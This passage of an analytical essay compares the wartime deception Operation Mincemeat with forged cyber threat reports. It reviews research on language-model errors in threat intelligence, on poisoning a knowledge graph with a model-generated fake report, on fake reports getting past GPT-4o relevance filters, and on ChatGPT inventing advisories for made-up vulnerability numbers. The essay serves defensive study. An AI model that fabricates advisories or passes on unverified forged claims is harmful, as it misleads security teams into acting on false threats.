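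The wrong answers may name real groups and flaws. A long report often mentions other groups, or flaws that the same group used in an earlier attack, and Mezzi and colleagues think the models confused this background with the attack in question. A defender who patches one of those flaws fixes a real problem but may delay a more urgent repair.

Showing the models worked examples helped with software flaws but made them worse at naming the attackers. Further training on similar reports also had mixed results. Gemini became much better at identifying how the attackers got in but worse at identifying who they were.

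Mezzi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. For software flaws, confidence and accuracy differed by 28 percentage points on average. This matters when a system automatically accepts any answer above a set confidence level.

Their complaint about inconsistency is less convincing for this task. They put the same questions to the models ten times, and the range of uncertainty around the average scores was at most 2 or 3 percentage points. But the answers about individual reports could still have varied while the average stayed steady.

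The title's claim was fair for these models, but they date from 2024. Current models would very probably do better, although Vasan and colleagues' results suggest they would still miss things.

*CyberThreat-Eval* measured similar errors on tasks drawn from the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts, again with older models. The first task was triage, and the published rates imply that experts had accepted 99 articles. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 98 of them, along with 175 that the experts had rejected. A newer model, o3-mini, accepted 136 of the rejected articles but missed nine that the experts had accepted.

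In triage, accepting too many reports is probably safer than rejecting too many, but the team's analysts typically need several hours to work through each incident.

The models did fairly well at copying indicators of compromise out of articles. Between 82 and 88 per cent of the indicators each model listed were right, except for one smaller model at 69 per cent. They were much worse at matching the attackers' behaviour to MITRE's catalogue of methods. Only 28 per cent of GPT-4o's matches were right, and it found 23 per cent of the methods the experts had identified.

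Microsoft's team built a system that checks the models' output against outside databases and uses feedback from experts. According to the paper's text, this raised the accuracy of indicators by 26 percentage points, but the detailed results show gains of only 2 to 5. GPT-4o gained 2.6 points, so the 26 may be 2.6 with the decimal point misplaced. The checks also raised o3-mini's accuracy on attack methods from 35 to 42 per cent, though it found slightly fewer of them. These improvements are useful, but much of the output was still wrong.

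Analysts also miss information. In one case, the system reported that many MikroTik routers had shipped with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which attackers had exploited. The analyst reviewing the case had read several articles without noticing this. A fair comparison would count the analysts' errors as well as the models', but *CyberThreat-Eval* treats the experts' answers as correct.

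### When software stores a false report

An error in a report can outlast the report if software copies it into a database. Ranade and colleagues showed how in 2021, using a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Each entry records a relationship between two things, such as an attack and a method the attackers used.

The researchers' graph already held facts from genuine reports linking the SolarWinds attack to malicious code, a weak password and Orion, the SolarWinds product involved. They then gave their extraction software a sentence from the generated article about a "killswitch service", in which a user clicks an icon to connect to a page.

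The software first picked out the things the sentence named, labelling "SolarWinds hack" as an attack campaign and "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as methods of attack. It then worked out how they were related and recorded that the SolarWinds attackers had used both methods, without checking whether this was true.

The researchers then queried the graph as an analyst might. A query for campaigns that had involved clicking an icon returned SolarWinds. A query for the SolarWinds attackers' methods returned a list of four, two from genuine reports and two from the fake one. The list did not show the source of each method.

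That loss of context is the main danger. A person reading the original article might notice that the killswitch story is odd, but someone who sees only "clicks an icon" in a list of results has much less information to judge it by. Other systems may also use the graph to generate alerts. Ranade and colleagues warn that false entries could then cause false alarms or lead a system to treat something dangerous as harmless.

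The researchers did not test those later effects. They used their own graph, inserted the false text themselves, and never released the fakes. The experiment shows that this software would store and return a false claim, but not how often a forged report would get into a working system or whether anyone would act on it. The true entries also stayed in place, so an analyst would still have found the correct information beside the false entries.

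Even without a forger, a model can add the same kind of false link by misreading a genuine report. At the error rates Mezzi and colleagues found, a large database would contain many such links. *CyberThreat-Eval* gives an example in which a model mistook a source code identifier for a malicious file's fingerprint. An automated system could have stored that error as an indicator and passed it on.

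Later work on automated systems, including that of Meng and colleagues, focuses more on these ordinary failures. Recording the source beside each fact would let an operator find and remove everything that came from a discredited report.

Ranade and colleagues suggest scoring sources by how much the user trusts them and checking whether a new claim fits what others have reported. The scores should help against an unknown website, but they would not catch a model's misreading of a trusted one. The consistency check might catch such a misreading, but it would probably also screen out some genuine early warnings.

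## Where the wartime comparison holds and where it fails

Many writers have compared wartime deception with AI-generated fakes, but most of them were writing about fake videos, public opinion or traps for hackers. For threat reports, the comparison explains quite well why experts accept forgeries when they judge them by reading alone. It is a poor guide to how often this happens or how much harm it does, mainly because threat hunters can check many claims that German officers could not.

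### Who has made the comparison

In *Controlling the information space*, published on the US Army's website, Struve (2026) tells the story of Major Martin and ends with a warning about deepfakes and invented news stories. He wants people to verify information whatever its source. He says only a few German soldiers were left on Sicily when the Allies landed, which greatly exaggerates what the letters achieved.

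Sensity's *Deepfakes and Generative AI are reshaping intelligence in war scenarios* calls Mincemeat a "fascinating precursor" to AI-generated deception. Sensity sells software that detects deepfakes, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *From Operation Mincemeat to Social Media Deceit* focuses more on the public, whom an enemy can now reach directly through social media. The British, by contrast, had to convince only Hitler and a few officers, so it did not matter what ordinary Germans thought about Sardinia.

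Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that the main change is who can deceive. States have always lied in wartime, but now nearly anyone in a conflict can fabricate realistic text, audio and video of the other side's leaders. Byman and his co-authors also expect such tactics to fail often.

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, comes closest to the problem of threat reports because he writes about intelligence officers who must judge what a source gives them. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, warns that agents can use language models to keep inventing plausible intelligence for as long as someone pays for it.

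People who defend computer networks also borrow from the war, but usually with the roles reversed, so that the defender deceives the intruder. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) cites Operation Bodyguard and proposes adapting the same ideas to protect information. Zeltser, in *Cybersecurity Deception Lessons from World War II*, compares Allied deception with honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders. *WiP* (2024) cautions that some military methods carry over to computers better than others.

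In a letter to the journal *Inference*, Bringsjord and two co-authors (2022) argued that no AI could invent or see through a deception like Operation Mincemeat without human guidance, because machines cannot originate stories. This is much less plausible now that language models write original fiction and can search a long document for contradictions.

### Why experts might fail in the same way

Knowing a subject well does not teach someone to recognise forged documents about it. Von Roenne knew a great deal about Allied divisions, and the professionals whom Ranade and colleagues tested knew a great deal about cyberattacks. But people in either job rarely find out which documents they read were forged, so they get little practice at recognising forgeries.

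A forgery also only has to pass the checks that people actually make. No first-rate pathologist examined Major Martin, though one would have exposed him. The rules of the GPT-2 experiment did not allow web searches, which would have exposed many of the model's inventions.

Readers also favour what fits their expectations. Hitler expected a landing in the Balkans. The participants in the experiments had expectations about style and tended to accept texts that sounded like threat reports.

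The experiments and Mincemeat make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The participants in the experiments had nothing to lose, but the German officers had a lot to lose and still accepted the letters. Mincemeat alone could be a famous fluke, but the experimenters counted every judgement, right or wrong. The similarity is therefore probably real, though it supports only the narrow claim that experts are unreliable when they judge by reading alone.

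### Provenance

German officers read the letters believing that they came from a drowned courier and that the British badly wanted them back. The British had staged the evidence for both beliefs. But the participants in the experiments saw extracts with no source given.

We therefore can't learn much from Mincemeat about whether experts can spot a fake from its wording, or from the experiments about whether they would see through a false source. A forger who provided a believable source might fool threat hunters more often than GPT-2 did, but a fake report with no source would probably fool them less often at work than it did in the tests.

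Readers may trust their own records most of all. *Cyber Intelligence and Influence* (Neilsen, 2023) defends this kind of deception as a way to prevent atrocities and takes the double agent Eddie Chapman as a model. In 1944 the Germans relied on Chapman to report where their V-weapons were landing in London. On MI5's orders he sent false results so that the Germans would shift their aim towards less populated areas. Neilsen proposes a modern equivalent in which spies alter the data inside an opponent's own network.

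Ranade and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that an insider could plant false threat intelligence in a company's private data. People seldom doubt such data because, according to *WiP*, computers are usually accurate about themselves, which also makes them good places to put a lie. Checking outside sources more carefully would not help much. But altering a company's records requires working there or having broken in, and far fewer people could do that than could post a false report on the web.

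### Expectation

The British tailored their deception to Hitler's fears, but nobody tailored GPT-2's output to its readers, so the experiments probably understate how well a forger could deceive a team whose worries are well known. However, a threat hunter reads about many attackers and is unlikely to hold any one belief as firmly as Hitler held his about the Balkans.

Language models may make tailoring much cheaper. Mulligan describes a listener who hears a message whose force comes partly from the truth and partly from the speaker's skill at persuasion, and who cannot separate the two. A standard formula from statistics makes this exact. If the two parts vary independently and follow bell curves, the share of the message's force that the listener should credit is

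w = σ²(truth) / (σ²(truth) + σ²(skill))

where each σ² measures how much that part varies from one message to the next. If the two vary equally, the listener should credit half of the message's force. If skill varies three times as much as truth, the listener should credit only a quarter. The listener then has good reason to be less moved by every message, including the true warnings.

### Other channels

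The British controlled much of what the Germans could check the letters against. Small Wars Journal's *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2025), by two US Army majors, describes an even more thorough effort in Scotland, where the British invented most of a Fourth Army that was supposedly about to invade Norway. Its radio operators produced a believable amount of traffic, local newspapers printed the soldiers' wedding announcements, and the radio reported their football results. The Germans correctly judged in 1943 that the Allies could not invade Norway, but they still believed the army existed.

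The same article describes a modern counterpart from early 2023, when Facebook pages showed the soldiers and equipment of two Ukrainian brigades, the 88th Mechanized and the 13th Jager. Journalists found the numbering odd and asked Ukraine's General Staff, which quickly denied that the units existed. The pages may have been a military deception, a scam or the work of real soldiers who had given themselves a new name. Small Wars Journal treats the case as evidence of how little it takes to invent a unit. That is fair, but a simple enquiry was enough to discredit these units, and a German officer in 1943 could not have asked the War Office in London.

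A forger today controls a much smaller share of the available channels than the British did, which favours the threat hunter. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because many channels copy one another. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) describes how scammers on web forums claim to have stolen a company's data when the data is invented or years old. News sites and threat feeds sometimes repeat the claim before anyone has verified it. Ten websites that copied the same forum post are effectively one channel, and are no more likely than a single website to expose the lie.

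False information from other channels can also outweigh a genuine document. In Struve's account of the Korean War, North Korean and Chinese operatives in Japan discovered part of the American plan for a landing on Korea's west coast in 1950. The Americans responded by using false radio traffic and further leaks to stage preparations for a landing at Kunsan, well to the south. They then landed at Incheon and achieved surprise.

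### Feedback to the deceiver

The British knew how Mincemeat was going because they were reading German messages. No published account seems to describe how the forger of a threat report would learn whether a particular security team had believed it. The forger could see whether other websites repeated the report, but usually not what the team decided. This favours the threat hunter, because a forger who cannot tell that a story is failing cannot repair it. An intruder already reading the team's email would know what it had decided, but would have less need of a forged report.

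Feedback matters to the deceiver even when the enemy sees through the deception. Small Wars Journal suggests that once an enemy has dismissed an invented unit as fake, a real unit could wear its badges, and the enemy would distrust sightings of the real unit. This works only if the deceiver knows what the enemy has dismissed.

### Cost and number

Montagu and Cholmondeley spent months on one corpse and three letters, while a language model can write thousands of reports in far less time. Mulligan points out that fabricators who backed up their stories with convincing photographs or documents used to have an intelligence service helping them. Now anyone can produce such material.

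This makes the threat hunter's position worse, mostly because of the number of fakes. Mulligan imagines a country that hides its important telephone calls by generating ten fake calls for every real one. Suppose there are 100 real calls and 1,000 fakes, and a good analyst rejects 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the real calls. The analyst accepts 90 real calls and 100 fakes, so more than half of the accepted calls are fake. Given 1,000 reports of which only ten were forged, the same analyst would accept one forgery and 891 genuine reports.

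Mulligan's solution is to use a different kind of source. An intercept supplies the words of a call but cannot show whether the call was real. A human agent might know that the call took place, even without knowing what was said, so the two sources together could identify a genuine call and its contents.

Forging in large numbers can also expose the forger, as happened when a sudden rush of altered ransomware files appeared on VirusTotal. Language models make text cheap to produce, but the rest of a deception can still be expensive. Zeltser concluded from the wartime record that deception needs central management and may be practical only for well-funded organisations. Mincemeat relied on a submarine, a naval attaché and a team of codebreakers, and writing the letters was probably not the most expensive part.

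### The reader's means of checking

The Germans could not fully test the claim that the Allies would land in Greece until the invasion began. A threat report mostly describes things that already exist, such as a flaw in a program or a malicious file, so the reader can often check them directly. This is probably the largest difference between the two cases, and it strongly favours the threat hunter.

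Bringsjord argues that every fake conceals at least one inconsistency, because a lie must conflict with something the liar knows. He gives the example of a student who misses an exam and claims to have driven himself to the emergency room. If he did, the hospital's cameras should have recorded him. The logic is sound, but the contradiction may be between the story and outside facts, and a reader can find it only with access to those facts. The professor can ask about the recording, whereas von Roenne had no way to check the story he was given against the Allied invasion plan. A threat hunter's position is usually more like the professor's.

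The Germans also had no way to ask General Nye whether he meant what he had written, but today it can be easy to check with a message's supposed author. In March 2022 a faked video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his people to surrender. His office disowned it immediately, according to Byman and colleagues.

Some threat reports do resemble invasion plans. If a report claims that a group will attack banks next month, or that a particular government ordered an attack, the reader has much less to check it against. Software also does little to help identify attackers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reports that no language model in the work it reviewed could tell similar attackers apart to an analyst's standard.

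New flaws are also hard to check. Shafee and colleagues cite research that found Twitter posts about flaws up to 148 days before the US vulnerability database published them. An analyst who checked the database during those months would have found no entry, even though the warning was true.

### Software as a reader

People read the Mincemeat letters at every stage, but software now often processes threat intelligence before a person reads it. In the typical system that Shafee and colleagues describe, a program collects text from blogs, forums and social media, and a model picks out what seems relevant. An analyst then reviews the alerts before the system ranks them and staff act.

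Shafee and colleagues wrote fake reports to get past the model at the relevance stage. A specialised classifier let through 97 per cent of them and GPT-4o let through 75 per cent. These figures are alarming but limited in scope, because the models only had to decide whether a report was about real security matters, not whether it was true. The danger is that people later in the process may assume the reports have already been checked for accuracy.

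The wartime comparison holds rather well for the division of work. An automated system can split the work as the men who handled Major Martin's case did, with no stage responsible for checking whether the report is genuine.

A language model can also supply false confirmation. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when given reference numbers for software flaws, wrote plausible advisories for 96 per cent of the real numbers and 97 per cent of the invented ones. An analyst who used it to confirm that a flaw existed would therefore have learned almost nothing. Newer models with access to the official register should do much better, because they can check the numbers against it.

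On balance, automated reading makes forged reports more dangerous, at least where the software acts before anyone verifies them. It could also help, because a program can run the same lookup on every report without tiring.

### The measure of success

After reading the letters, the Germans changed their orders and sent troops and boats to the wrong places. The professionals in the experiments only ticked a box. A person might tick "true" and still want confirmation before shutting down a server, so the experiments are weak evidence of practical harm.

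Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* reports that in a recent military exercise, experienced officers under time pressure made critical decisions based on fake media about an invented country called Valkenvania. A decision in an exercise is closer to real action than a label is, but nobody sent troops, and the company that ran the experiment sells deepfake detection.

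A deceiver can also succeed without being believed. Zeltser distinguishes deceptions that make one wrong answer attractive, as Mincemeat did, from those that only create uncertainty. A flood of doubtful reports could waste a security team's week even if no one believed any of them. Byman and colleagues describe a related danger for armies, which is that soldiers whose commanders have warned them about fake orders may ignore real ones. The experiments counted acceptance of fakes as the attacker's success, but if creating uncertainty is also a success, the genuine texts that readers rejected should count too.

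### Would a real attacker add a credible source?

A critic could argue that the experiments understate the danger because a real forger would make the report appear to come from somebody the reader trusts, not send out an anonymous extract. The wartime record supports this, as does the case of the North Korean hackers who built reputations as security researchers.

A credible source would help a particular forgery, but the effect on readers' overall performance depends on how many forgers can get one. Suppose a reader accepts only reports whose source they recognise and can confirm. If 90 of 100 genuine reports and 10 of 100 forgeries pass this test, the reader's d′ is about 2.6. If forgers improve and 60 of their 100 reports pass, d′ falls to about 1.0. That is a serious loss, but the score is still far better than those near zero in the experiments, where readers had no sources to judge.

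Attackers who add sources could therefore make the best forgeries more dangerous, even if readers as a group still did better than the experiments suggest. The rule also rejects ten genuine reports, which may include a first warning from an unknown researcher.

### Would a real threat hunter check?

The opposite criticism is that the experiments overstate the danger because a professional at work would look things up, as the 2021 researchers conceded in The Conversation. This criticism is strong for any report that includes a file or describes a software flaw.

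But people who can check don't always do so, and the Germans also could have checked more than they did. They had three days between receiving the letters and von Roenne's verdict, and nobody questioned the Spanish doctors in that time.

How threat hunters choose which reports to check also matters. Checking only those that look suspicious relies on the same judgement that failed in the experiments. The professionals in the 2021 test suspected only 21 per cent of the fakes, so a perfect lookup used only on the texts they suspected would have caught no more than that. A weaker check that exposed half of all forgeries would catch more if they applied it to every report.

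This criticism therefore holds for teams that check routinely, but it is much weaker for teams that rely on an expert to notice when something is wrong.

### One false report and two sets of checks

Imagine that a hospital's security team receives a report that appears to come from a well-known security company. It warns that a criminal group is breaking into hospitals through a flaw in a common type of network equipment. It gives a reference number for the flaw, the fingerprint of a malicious file and the address of the attackers' server, and it urges hospitals to switch the equipment off. The group and the equipment are real, but the attack is invented.

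The checks the Germans made would probably not stop this report. They judged the form and contents of the letters, and this report is well written and plausible. They accepted an account of the discovery from people who had an interest in it being true, much as the team might trust a colleague who was pleased to have found the report. They also asked whether the letters made sense, and this report does, because criminals do attack hospitals.

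Von Roenne's comparison with the 56th Division comes closest to a real test. The equivalent for the hospital's team would be noticing that the hospital uses a version of the equipment that the report does not mention. This could lead them to doubt the report and reject it, but if they followed von Roenne's example, they would assume that the report was incomplete and start planning the shutdown.

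A modern team has better options:

| Check | What the team finds | Does it stop the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the security company, using contact details the team already has | The company did not write the report | Yes |
| Look up the flaw's reference number | The number belongs to a different flaw, or the register has no entry | A mismatch does, unless it is a typing error; a missing entry does not, because the flaw may be new |
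| Ask the equipment's manufacturer | The manufacturer cannot reproduce the flaw | Usually |
| Find the file and run it in a sandbox | Nobody has the file, or it does not behave as described | Wrong behaviour does; a missing file only leaves the claim unsupported |
| Search the hospital's own logs | No trace of the file or the server | No, because the attackers may simply not have reached this hospital |

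The first check would probably be enough here, and it might take only one phone call. It would fail if someone had deceived the company, which then published the report in good faith. In that case, the team would have to rely on the manufacturer and the file.

The team can also choose a response that does little harm if the report is false. Until the answers arrive, it could limit access to the equipment and watch it closely, instead of switching it off and perhaps disrupting patients' care. The Germans had some similar choices, such as keeping reserves where they could move in either direction.

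None of this helps if a program acts on the report by copying the server's address into the hospital's list of blocked sites before anyone can telephone the company.

### What security teams can take from the comparison

The comparison gives security teams good reason not to treat an expert's impression as verification, however senior the expert. They should decide in advance which reports need checking, based on the action requested. They should telephone to confirm a request to shut down equipment, even if the report looks perfect, but a report that only adds background can wait.

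Pietrzak and colleagues think it almost impossible to verify everything on open platforms, and recommend that companies validate information when it enters their own systems. Shafee and colleagues also want early verification. Both suggestions are sensible, particularly for feeds that trigger automatic action. Companies that use models to draft reports may be able to add this step to their analysts' review, since *CyberThreat-Eval* found that analysts still have to put substantial effort into expanding and validating the drafts.

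Somebody should also be responsible for asking how a report arrived, a question that no German office took responsibility for. This means tracing repeated claims to their first source and counting them once. When a check neither confirms nor refutes a report, the team should keep it and check again later, because genuine early warnings often can't be confirmed either.

The comparison does not justify general suspicion. The Conversation's article ends with a call for everyone to be more vigilant, and Sensity calls for "heightened skepticism". Without better evidence, readers who follow this advice will probably reject true reports as well as false ones. Struve's advice to verify everything is better, but no team has time to investigate a thousand reports equally well.

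Mincemeat cannot be used to estimate how much harm a forged threat report would do, because it had a supporting deception that few forgers could match. The acceptance rates from the experiments cannot predict that harm either, because they come from small groups judging extracts on their own.
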